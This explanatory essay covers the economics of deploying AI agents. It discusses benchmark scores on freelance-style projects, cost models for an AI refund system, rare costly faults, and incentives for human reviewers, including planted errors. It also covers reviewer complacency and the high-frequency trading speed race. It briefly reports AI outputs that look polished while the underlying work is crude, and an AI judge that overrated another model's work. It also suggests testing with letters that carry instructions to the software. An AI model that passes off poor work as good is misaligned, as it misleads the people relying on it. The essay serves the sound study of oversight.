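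The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the ranking of 10 November, reported by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The record nearly tripled in four months, but a firm using any other model on the list would get about half that performance at most. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. Welingelichte Kringen notes that this must stop soon because the score can't exceed 100%.

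A 59% failure rate would be absurd for a refund office, but these projects are much longer than a refund claim. Agents do best at making sound effects, logos and reports, and at looking up data. They often fail on projects with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house. Length itself doesn't seem to matter much. In July the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often on projects that take a professional a long time as on short ones, so it doesn't use time horizons for this work. A manager therefore can't assume that a quick task is safe to hand over.

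Even at a 41% success rate, the savings depend on what the failures cost. In the July tests, each project had a computing budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had used an average of $50 per project, each acceptable project would have cost $316 in computation, including failed attempts. At the November success rate, that figure falls to $121. The freelancers' average price was about $580, so the client could save money, but would still have to find out which four projects in ten are acceptable.

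AI systems' mistakes can be difficult to detect because some of the failures look good. One brief was for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it on older models to match the human evaluators. The judge then rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects acceptable, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A firm that uses one AI system to measure another's error rate could likewise underestimate it, which would make automation look better than it is.

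Other tests of office work from late 2026 gave similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best two scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This is a score on a marking scheme, not the share of tasks that were ready to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score reported in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, at 53.9%.

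None of these scores shows whether an agent fails on the same cases every time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five of its attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of those right four times out of five. If the system always fails on damaged-goods claims, the retailer can send those to a clerk, but it has no such rule to follow if the failures are random.

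### Rare, very large losses

The formula *c* + *eL* uses an average loss, and a test on a few thousand claims will usually estimate that average from ordinary mistakes. Suppose a change to the retailer's price list makes the AI system read yen as dollars, so that it refunds $15,000 instead of 15,000 yen, which is worth about $100. After 134 such refunds, the retailer has lost about $2 million. Those refunds are fewer than one in a thousand of the year's claims, so the error rate still rounds to 4%.

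If a fault like this happens once a year, it adds $10 to the cost of each claim. When an ordinary error costs $50, the system then costs $13 a claim and the clerk costs $6. If the fault happens once in ten years, it adds $1, and the system is still cheaper at $4. The decision depends on how often the fault happens, which the retailer has probably never measured. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the firm, because the firm wouldn't survive to make up the loss through later savings.

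People cause rare disasters too. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings, lost £827 million and brought down the bank in 1995, but that took more than two years of hidden trades. Faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital over $400 million in under an hour in 2012. Clerks also tend to make different mistakes at different times, so a 4% error rate on about 550 claims a day could mean 22 wrong decisions every day. Software with the same error rate could get every decision wrong on one day in 25, because every copy follows the same instructions.

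Ordinary testing is a weak defence against rare or new faults. If a fault doesn't appear in *n* independent test cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To rule out a fault that affects one claim in 100,000, the retailer would need to test 300,000 claims without finding it, which is as many as the office handles in a year and a half. Even that wouldn't have found the yen fault, because it came from a change that didn't appear in any old claim.

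The retailer will learn more by looking for failures on purpose. It can feed the system claims with the wrong currency, a missing order number, the same request sent a thousand times, or a customer's letter that contains instructions to the software. It can cut off the order database halfway through a payment, and repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the model. It can also test expensive kinds of claims far more often than they occur. If one claim in 500 is for more than $1,000, a random test of 2,000 claims contains about four of them. Testing 1,000 past claims of that size gives a usable error rate, which the retailer can weight by how often such claims occur.

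After that, the system can make trial decisions on live claims while clerks still make the real ones. When the retailer lets the system pay claims, it can start with 1% of them, so a fault that the tests missed does little damage before somebody notices it.

Since no test can rule out every fault, the retailer also needs a limit on how much money the system can lose. Suppose the payment software blocks payouts above $10,000 an hour, and a manager checks the totals every eight hours. The yen fault then costs at most $80,000, or 40 cents a claim if it happens once a year. But a payment limit doesn't help honest customers whose claims the system wrongly rejects, and a day of wrong rejections looks to the retailer at first like a day of unusually low costs.

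## Deciding whether a person should check the output

A payout limit caps the loss from a runaway fault, but the retailer also loses money on the ordinary wrong decisions its AI system makes every day. The retailer can have a clerk approve or correct each decision, but this saves money only if the clerk finds enough errors.

When each error costs the retailer $200, the clerk and the system each cost $9 a claim in total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person reviews each of the system's decisions, which takes three minutes, costs $1.50 and catches 60% of the errors. The retailer then pays $1 a claim for the system and $1.50 for the review. Errors remain in 1.6% of claims, which adds an average of $3.20 across all claims. The total is $5.70 a claim, much less than the $9 for the clerk or the system alone.

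Then a new model cuts the system's error rate to 1%. Without review, a claim now costs $1 + 0.01 × $200 = $3.00. With review, it costs $2.50 + 0.004 × $200 = $3.30, so the retailer drops the review. In general, a review saves *eqL* per claim, where *e* is the error rate, *q* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *L* is the average loss from an error. The review is worth buying when it costs less than that. For the retailer, the break-even error rate is 1.25%.

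The retailer can drop the review without being careless, because the better system makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year without review, while the old one left 3,200 even after review. But reviewing the better system's decisions would have cut its errors to 800. The retailer saves $60,000 a year by letting the extra 1,200 errors through, or $50 per error. If each of those errors does more than $50 of harm to a customer, the retailer and its customers together would have been better off with the review.

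The retailer can also review only some claims. If damaged-goods claims make up a tenth of the total but contain half the errors, their error rate is 5%, and reviewing one costs $1.50 and saves $6 on average. Having clerks review only these claims lowers the average cost to $2.55 a claim, which is less than the cost of reviewing every claim or none.

### Paying a reviewer to pay attention

The retailer pays $1.50 for three minutes of a person's time, but the person can approve a claim in two seconds without checking it and spend the rest on something else. Since the system is usually right, the retailer may not notice for months. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, showed that preventing people from skipping the check can become more expensive as the AI gets more accurate, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

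Imagine that the retailer uses freelance reviewers, who could earn $1.50 elsewhere in the time a careful review takes. It pays them a bonus *B* whenever the final decision on a claim is correct. A reviewer who approves everything gets the bonus with probability 1 − *e*. A careful one also gets it when the system is wrong and the review catches the error, so the probability rises to 1 − *e* + *eq*. Careful reading therefore adds *eqB* to the reviewer's expected pay. If the effort costs the reviewer *k*, it is worth making only when

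*B* ≥ *k*/(*eq*).

| System's error rate | What a careful review saves the retailer, per claim | Bonus needed per correct claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.80 | $62.50 |
| 1% | $1.20 | $250 |
| 0.1% | $0.12 | $2,500 |

Nearly every final decision is correct, so the retailer would owe the bonus on nearly every claim. At a 4% error rate, the retailer would pay more than $60 per claim for a review that saves it $4.80.

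Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, reach the same condition in a model where reviewers can choose any level of effort. The cost of a little more effort replaces *k*, and how much that effort raises the chance of catching an error replaces *q*. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. Ordinary spot checks don't help, because the system is usually right on the checked claims too. If the retailer checks one claim in 100 and pays only on those, the bonus has to be 100 times larger. Yin and colleagues also considered more complex schemes, such as a prize for a high score over many claims. They proved that if a single rule based on the accuracy of final decisions has to work at every error rate, its payments must grow without limit as errors become rarer, though they may grow much more slowly than in the table.

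The result depends on Yin and colleagues' assumption that payments can't be negative, which means the retailer can't fine anyone. With fines, the retailer could pay $2.50 a claim and take back $62.50 for each wrong final decision, and a careful reviewer would still earn $1.50 a claim on average. At a 0.1% error rate, the fine would have to be $2,500, which few people on $30 an hour would accept. The threat of dismissal can replace a fine only if the fine is no larger than what the job is worth to the reviewer.

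The retailer could also pay reviewers for the errors they catch rather than for correct final decisions. It would have to record the system's original decisions and confirm each correction. The bonus would have to be just as large, but the retailer would owe it only when a reviewer caught an error, so it would average $1.50 a claim. However, at a 0.1% error rate, a careful reviewer would earn the $2,500 bonus only about once in 83 hours of reading. A reviewer who found nothing for two weeks might reasonably conclude that the reading was a waste of time.

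According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may instead delay advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Relying on it entirely seems the most likely choice for refund claims, where a single failure costs little. The paradox matters more when errors are rare and expensive. If an error cost $20,000, reviewing a system with a 0.1% error rate would save $12 a decision. The firm would then want a careful reviewer but couldn't get one with an accuracy bonus it could afford.

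### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose making errors common again. The retailer replaces some of the system's decisions with wrong ones before the reviewer sees them, and pays a bonus for each planted error the reviewer corrects. If it does this on a share *ρ* of claims, the bonus only has to be *k*/(*ρq*), whatever the system's own error rate. With planted errors in 2% of claims, the bonus is $125. A careful reviewer earns it about once every four hours, and it costs the retailer an average of $1.50 a claim. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine.

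Planted errors also show what share of errors each reviewer catches, which the retailer otherwise has to guess.

The method fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors without reading the claims, because they can then approve everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest using real mistakes that the system made in the past and somebody has since corrected. Invented errors are easier to produce but may look different from the system's own. If reviewers can only partly tell them apart, the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. In simulations of data labelling, the method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 70–80%. The simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the theory predicts, so the result doesn't show how much the method would save with tired human clerks. The retailer also has to remove the planted decisions before they reach a customer.

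At a 1% error rate, the retailer still loses money on review even if the reviewer is perfectly motivated, because the review saves $1.20 and costs $1.50.

### Work that is cheap to automate but expensive to verify

A clerk can review a refund in three minutes because the order, the photograph and the policy are all available. For other work, a person may have to repeat the whole task or wait years to find out whether the result was good. Catalini and colleagues base a theory of automation on this difference in how hard work is to check.

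For each task, they ask whether automating it costs less than a worker's wage, and whether verifying the result costs less than someone would pay to have it checked. They call the tasks that pass both tests the "safe industrial zone", and those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". People keep doing the remaining tasks, some of which also cost too much to verify.

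They write the cost of verifying a task as

*w* × *t*/*S*,

where *t* is the time until the true result appears, *S* is the verifier's experience and *w* is the verifier's wage. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. Nobody spends those years checking, but somebody is responsible for the investment until the result is known. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. It also raises the wage. If one verifier has twice another's experience but earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

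Refund claims differ in the same way, because wrong payments are easier to discover than wrong refusals. If the retailer spends its checking budget where errors are easiest to find, its reviewers will look for fraud and overlook honest customers who were wrongly refused.

Catalini and colleagues use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between the share of tasks that AI agents can do affordably and the share that people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen, because automation is getting cheaper faster than verification. For tasks in the gap, a firm can profit from using a system that nobody checks, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. A second AI system is a poor substitute for a human checker if it has the same blind spots as the first. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms should be liable for the harm and should invest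 in verification as part of production, including records of what agents do and reliable data on how the agents' decisions turn out.

This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues don't measure the gap. Their model also counts unverified AI work as adding nothing useful to output, which seems too harsh. At a 1% error rate, the refund system does useful work without anyone reviewing its individual decisions. A retailer can also estimate the error rate by having clerks decide a sample of claims again. Repeating 2,000 claims a year, at $5 each, would add only 5 cents to the average cost of handling a claim. Sampling works when a firm makes thousands of similar decisions and can eventually recognise the bad ones. The theory is more convincing for a single decision, such as where to build a warehouse, because sampling can't help there.

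### How people and AI systems perform together

These figures assume that the reviewer never reverses a correct decision. If reviewers reverse 1% of the system's correct decisions, the cost per claim at a 4% error rate rises from $5.70 to $7.62, which is still less than the cost without review. But at a 2% error rate, it rises from $4.10 to $6.06, which is more than the $5 the retailer would pay without review.

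*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but if newer ones beat people at more tasks, adding a person should make the result worse more often.

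*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports a later online fact-checking experiment in which reviewers failed in both ways. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. This resembles reviewing only the damaged-goods claims, and it fits the Wharton summary's advice to prefer systems with predictable weaknesses. The policy fails when the AI is confident but wrong, because nobody checks those cases.

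A better AI can also make the person reviewing its output less accurate. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an early model of this by the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors. In the model, a firm may do better to leave decisions with people even when the AI decides better, because having the authority motivates them to pay attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the effect by randomly varying the quality of the AI recommendations given to 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately. Those with the worse AI spent longer on each résumé and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

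These results are a reason to doubt the refund calculation's assumption that *q* stays at 60% when the system improves. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 4% to 2%, but the reviewers relax and catch only 15% of errors. Then 1.7% of claims go wrong, slightly more than the 1.6% before the improvement.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, attribute such losses to workers' beliefs about the AI. In their model, a worker divides limited time between doing each project well and doing more projects. A more capable AI improves the joint result if the worker judges its ability correctly. If the worker overrates it, a larger AI model can reduce total output over some range, because the worker reduces effort faster than the AI improves. If the worker underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

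People misjudge how much AI helps them. Qi and Wang cite METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer, and afterwards still believed that the tools had saved them time. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to measure a system's value by asking its users.

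Correcting workers' beliefs about the AI may not make them check enough. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who judge the AI correctly and act in their own interest. A worker may lose less from an error than the employer does, and so check less than the employer would like. Workers in the model also tend to delegate either all of a given kind of task or none of it, so a tiny difference in how well two people spot errors can lead one to use the AI and the other to avoid it. Workers who are good at checking become more valuable to the employer, while some of the others become less valuable than they were before they had the AI, even though they are acting sensibly.

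### Losing attention and skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents create the same problem. Agents produce long records of plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly ask the user for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

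The refund office might not notice this from its own records. At a 4% error rate, reviewers who catch 60% of errors correct 2.4% of claims. If their attention slips and they catch only 15%, they correct 0.6%. Careful reviewers would also correct 0.6% of claims if the system's error rate were 1%. A manager who sees corrections fall may therefore cancel the review, believing the system has improved, when the office has been spending $9.30 a claim and needs better reviewing to get back to $5.70. The office could tell the two cases apart by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals may also teach a system to repeat its mistakes.

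In experiments he describes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) found that this reliance grew more over time when assistants gave direct answers than when they helped people think a problem through. When the assistant later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A trial in the first week, while the clerks are still suspicious of the software, could therefore overstate how many errors they will catch a year later.

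People lose skill more slowly than they lose attention, and there is less direct evidence of skill loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to assist with colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues review other studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, though a short experiment on essay writing can't show what happens to a clerk over five years.

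New staff may never learn to recognise a suspicious claim, because clerks learn this by deciding hundreds of ordinary claims, and the AI system takes over that work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They also point out that experienced staff who write down what they know provide material for training their replacements.

The retailer could have people decide a twentieth of its claims without help. Each of those 10,000 claims would cost $9 instead of $5.70, adding $33,000 a year. The retailer could afford that, but a firm trying to reduce this year's costs has little reason to pay for a benefit that arrives years later and goes to a competitor if the clerk changes jobs.

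### What better review requires

Many of these failures come from badly designed review, so a firm may be able to fix them. Qi and Wang cite a 2024 study of demand planning by Brau and colleagues. In that study, a carefully designed process for combining people and software beat both the software alone and the usual practice of letting planners adjust the software's forecasts.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important steps and to help reviewers catch up on what an agent is doing. Employers should rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. A firm can also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's, which stops them from anchoring on its answer. But a clerk who does this has to decide the whole claim, which costs nearly $5, so the refund office could afford it only for a few difficult cases.

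Explanations from the system are a cheaper aid, but Spatola cites research showing that they reduce over-reliance only when reading them is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to make the effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment that used bonuses to provide such a reason. Bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was likely to add most improved the results of people working with AI. They also increased the mental effort required, and people completed fewer tasks.

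All of these measures require a decision that can wait for a person, such as whether to issue a refund. Many share trades can't wait that long. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system and enough time to check its decisions. If a manager sets each reviewer a target of 60 claims an hour, the reviewer can't spend three minutes on each claim, whatever the written policy requires.

Suppose these changes raise the cost of a review from $1.50 to $2.50 and the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%. At a 4% error rate, the total cost per claim falls from $5.70 to $5.10, so the retailer should make the changes. At a 1% error rate, the total is $3.90 with the better review and $3.00 with no review. The retailer would then keep a reviewer only if an error cost it more than about $310, or if the law required one.

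## What speed is worth, and the race for it in high-frequency trading

Reviewing an AI system's decisions takes time as well as money. The refund office's software might decide a claim within a minute, but if a clerk has to approve it, the claim may wait until the next morning for a three-minute check. Latency is the delay between an event and a system's response to it. A firm that wants lower latency may remove the reviewer even when the review would pay for itself.

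Absolute speed is useful regardless of how fast competitors are. A customer who gets a refund on Tuesday instead of Friday has the money three days sooner, even if every other retailer is just as fast. Relative speed helps a business only while it is faster than its rivals. If a retailer wins customers because its refunds arrive before a competitor's, it loses that advantage as soon as the competitor catches up.

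Most spending on speed buys some of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two similar retailers can each pay $100,000 a year to offer instant refunds. If only one does, it takes $150,000 a year in profit from the other.

| Retailer's yearly gain or loss (invented) | Rival stays slow | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer stays slow | $0 | −$150,000 |
| Retailer speeds up | $50,000 | −$100,000 |

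Speeding up is the retailer's best choice whatever its rival does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The rival faces the same choice. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both speed up and each ends up $100,000 worse off than if neither had.

Customers still gain from the shorter wait. If that is worth $60,000 a year to each shop's customers, the two shops have spent $200,000 to give customers a benefit of $120,000. If it were worth $130,000 at each shop, the race would be good for society, though the shops would still lose money. So whether a speed race is wasteful depends on how much absolute speed it produces.

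### Retailers that change prices at different speeds

Online shops also differ in how often they change prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy drugs at five large US online retailers. Two could change prices every hour, one did so daily and two weekly. For the same product, the daily retailer charged roughly 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers roughly 30% more.

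Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which the faster retailer's software reacts to the slower one's price. Suppose the slow shop considers cutting a $10 packet to $9.50 for the week. The fast shop would undercut it within the hour, so the cut would win few customers. The slow shop therefore keeps its price high, and the fast shop needs to charge only a little less. Even without an agreement, both shops end up charging more than if they had set their prices at the same time. In Brown and MacKay's simulation, average prices were about 5% higher.

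The price gaps were observed, while the 5% comes from the model. Shops also differ in delivery and in the customers they attract, which could account for part of the gaps. In the model, customers pay higher prices because the shops differ in speed. If the slow shops matched the fast shop's speed, ordinary price competition would return and all the shops would earn less, which may explain why the slow shops had not caught up. In high-frequency trading, by contrast, a slow firm has a strong incentive to catch up.

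### How traders race on an exchange

Most share exchanges use a continuous order book, which handles orders one at a time as they arrive. In an example from *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013), sellers have offered 1,000 shares at $100.01 and another 1,000 at $100.02. A buyer who wants 1,500 shares and will pay up to $100.02 gets all the cheaper shares and 500 of the others. If several sellers ask the same price, the exchange fills the oldest order first. Traders can cancel an order at any time until somebody accepts it.

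An investor who wants to sell might have to wait for a buyer. A market maker removes that wait by continuously offering to buy and sell, for example at $99.99 and $100.01. If it buys a share from one investor and sells it to another, it earns the 2-cent gap, called the spread. Investors pay the spread to trade immediately, so they are buying absolute speed.

The market maker's danger is that its price goes out of date. On 9 August 2011, futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, jumped in price in Chicago. For a moment, the price in New York of a fund that tracks the same index didn't move. A race to exploit this kind of gap goes as follows:

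1. The Chicago price jumps, and every fast trader can see that the fund is now worth more than the market maker is asking for it.
2. The market maker sends the exchange a message to cancel its old offer.
3. At the same moment, other traders send orders to buy at the old price.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time. If a buyer's order comes first, the market maker has to sell for less than the fund is worth. If the cancellation comes first, the buyers get nothing.

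This is latency arbitrage, which traders also call sniping. The winner doesn't need to know anything the market maker doesn't, since the Chicago price is public and both saw it at the same time.

If *N* traders, including the market maker, are equally fast, each has the same chance of being first, so the market maker loses the race (*N* − 1)/*N* of the time. That is half the time with two traders and 90% of the time with ten. These odds don't change if all the traders buy the same faster equipment.

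The market maker recovers these losses by charging a wider spread. Budish and colleagues calculate how wide, and an invented example shows the reasoning. Each minute, nine investors each buy or sell one share, and one news item moves the share's value up or down by 10 cents. The market maker sells to investors at *h* cents above the true value and buys from them at *h* cents below it, so it collects 9*h* cents a minute. A trader who snipes the market maker after a jump gains 10 − *h* cents.

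Any fast firm can choose between making markets and sniping, so both have to pay equally well. That happens when

9*h* = 10 − *h*,

which gives *h* = 1 cent and a spread of 2 cents. Investors pay 9 cents a minute in total, and the fast firms share it.

| Equally fast firms | Market maker's chance of losing a race | Income of each firm (cents a minute) | Income of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4.5 | 9 |
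| 5 | 80% | 1.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.9 | 9 |

New firms join until the income just covers the cost of being fast. If speed costs each firm 1.8 cents a minute, five firms take part and spend the entire 9 cents on it. If the equipment becomes half as expensive, ten firms take part and still spend 9 cents in total. Investors gain nothing from the cheaper equipment, because the spread depends on how often the price jumps and how many investors trade, not on what speed costs.

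Sniping also makes large trades expensive. Suppose only three of the nine investors want a second share. A sniper will take every share on offer at the old price, so the second share is as risky for the market maker as the first but brings in a third of the income. The equation becomes 3*h* = 10 − *h*, and the charge on the second share rises to 2.5 cents.

In the model, sniping is the only reason for a spread, so without it the spread would be zero. Real market makers also lose money to traders who know more than they do, and would charge a spread to cover those losses under any exchange design.

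### A $300 million cable

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. For comparison, a blink takes about 400 milliseconds. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds.

Budish and colleagues used exchange records from 2005 to 2011 to measure how much traders could earn from such speed. They looked for moments when the prices of the Chicago futures and the New York fund had moved far enough apart for a trader to profit by buying one and selling the other, after paying the spread on both. They found about 900 of these opportunities on an average day. Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points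 per unit traded, apart from a rise during the 2008 financial crisis.

Competition shortened the time available to collect the profit but did not reduce the profit itself, although in most markets one would expect it to. The number of opportunities rose and fell with how much prices moved each day and showed no steady decline. This fits the model, in which faster equipment changes who can compete for the profit but not how large it is.

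Budish and colleagues estimate that a simple trading rule could have earned about $75 million a year from this one pair of investments. They calculated this figure rather than measuring traders' actual profits. They had New York data from only one exchange, so they scaled the result up to cover the others. But they think a more sophisticated rule would have earned more, and hundreds of other pairs of investments move together in the same way.

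Human traders couldn't have competed for most of these profits even in 2005, since a person needs around a fifth of a second just to react to a signal. Cutting the window from 97 milliseconds to 7 made one firm's machines faster than another's without replacing any more human decisions.

Budish and colleagues describe the spending as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the five firms in the invented case all agreed to use slow, free equipment. They would still race after every jump and each would win as often as before, but together they would keep the 9 cents a minute that they now spend on speed. Any one of them could then buy the fast equipment and win every race, and the others would have to buy it too.

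But an agreement among the firms wouldn't help investors. The market maker would still lose four races in five, so it would charge the same spread. Investors pay for the sniping whether or not the firms spend the money on cables. To lower the spread, the exchange has to change how it handles orders.

### What the London Stock Exchange's records show

Ordinary market data can't show how common these races are, because they include only orders that trade or join the queue. If five traders try to buy at an old price, the data show one purchase and no sign of the four who were too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this by using the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including the replies sent to traders whose attempts failed. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the data. They cover about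 2.2 billion messages about shares in the 350 largest companies, sent over 43 trading days in 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants sent messages targeting the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader couldn't have been reacting to the first. The maximum gap allowed was usually around 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

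For a typical company among the largest 100, a race took place about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel about two kilometres. In about 4% of races, the trader whose message reached the exchange first lost, because messages pass through several entry points, some of which are slightly slower.

Races to trade each of these large companies' shares took up less than a twentieth of a second per day, but they accounted for about 20% of all trading by value. Six firms won 82% of the races and made up 87% of the losers. Only a small group of firms is therefore fast enough to compete, and chance plays a large part in which of them wins.

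Being among the fastest protects a market maker only a little in races. Aquilina and colleagues compared the price of each trade with the market price ten seconds later. In races, market makers among the top six firms lost an average of 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded, while slower ones lost 1.9. Both groups made a small profit on trades outside races. This supports the model, in which a fast market maker still loses most of the time when several others are just as fast.

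Most races are worth very little. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary of the London research, puts the average profit at about two pounds, but there were around 71,000 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 if they count only trading outside races. At half a basis point, a person who buys $10,000 of shares pays 50 cents, while a fund that trades $10 billion a year pays $500,000. They say that ordinary households saving for retirement needn't worry about this, which seems right, but the cost is substantial for large investors. They estimate that an exchange design without latency arbitrage would cut the spread, a measure of investors' trading costs, by 17%.

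These figures depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With a limit of 50 microseconds, races make up 10% of trading and the possible saving falls to 7%. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, they make up 44% and the saving rises to 42%. The longer limit includes slower firms that were racing, but may also include traders who were reacting to different news.

Aquilina and colleagues apply the London rate to share trading worldwide and estimate a total of $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump and trading rise, they estimate $6.5–7.0 billion. These totals assume that other countries' markets work like London's did in 2015. That is a large assumption for the United States, where the same share trades on many exchanges and a price change on one can start a race on all the others. The totals also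 leave out bonds, currencies and futures.

In *Viewpoint*, the slides for a talk on exchange design, Budish (2023) gives a higher figure for the whole race, "on order of $10bn's per year". He doesn't limit it to shares, so it may be consistent with the London estimate, but it is too vague to use as a measurement.

The $5 billion is also the size of the prize, and the amount wasted may be smaller. In the model, new firms keep joining until they have together spent the whole prize on speed. In London, six firms won most of the races, which suggests that joining is difficult and that the winners may keep some of the prize as profit. That profit moves from investors to trading firms without using up resources such as cables or engineers' time.

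### How fast trading has become

In the early 2010s, traders commonly measured the race in milliseconds. By 2021 they used microseconds and sometimes nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and Budish described the same scale in 2023. Firms pay to put their computers in the exchange's building. According to Budish and colleagues, exchanges give each computer there the same length of cable, so nobody gains by being nearer. Light takes about five nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre, so an extra metre could decide a very close race.

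Firms use microwave links between cities, and in 2021 there were reports of plans for dedicated satellite links between North America, Europe and Asia. Some firms have moved their trading rules from software onto specialised chips.

The race for speed favours very simple decisions. A program that compares two prices and sends an order can run on a chip in well under a microsecond, while a language model needs far longer to write a single word. Firms can use more sophisticated AI to design trading rules or make slower decisions, but it is too slow to consult during a race. Competition on speed can therefore lead a firm to remove the person and also to use a less capable system. It also discourages safety checks because, as Budish and colleagues point out, checking for errors takes time.

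### What investors gained from automated trading

Investors gained a lot when computers replaced people in trading, and much of the evidence predates the fastest races. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied one such change in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), where liquidity means how easily and cheaply investors can trade. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange introduced software that published a share's new best prices whenever an order changed them, which staff on the trading floor had done by hand. The change made trading programs more useful because they rely on up-to-date prices.

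The exchange introduced the software for different shares at different times, so Hendershott and colleagues could compare shares that had it with shares that didn't yet. They found that automated trading narrowed the spread on large companies' shares but had no clear effect on small companies' shares. This is much better evidence than comparing spreads before and after computers arrived, because many other things were changing at the same time.

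Budish and colleagues accept this finding. They argue that information technology lowered the cost of trading, as it lowered costs in many other industries, but that the race for the last few milliseconds keeps the spread wider than it needs to be. Aquilina and colleagues add that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. If saving further microseconds were very valuable to investors, costs should have kept falling quickly as trading got faster.

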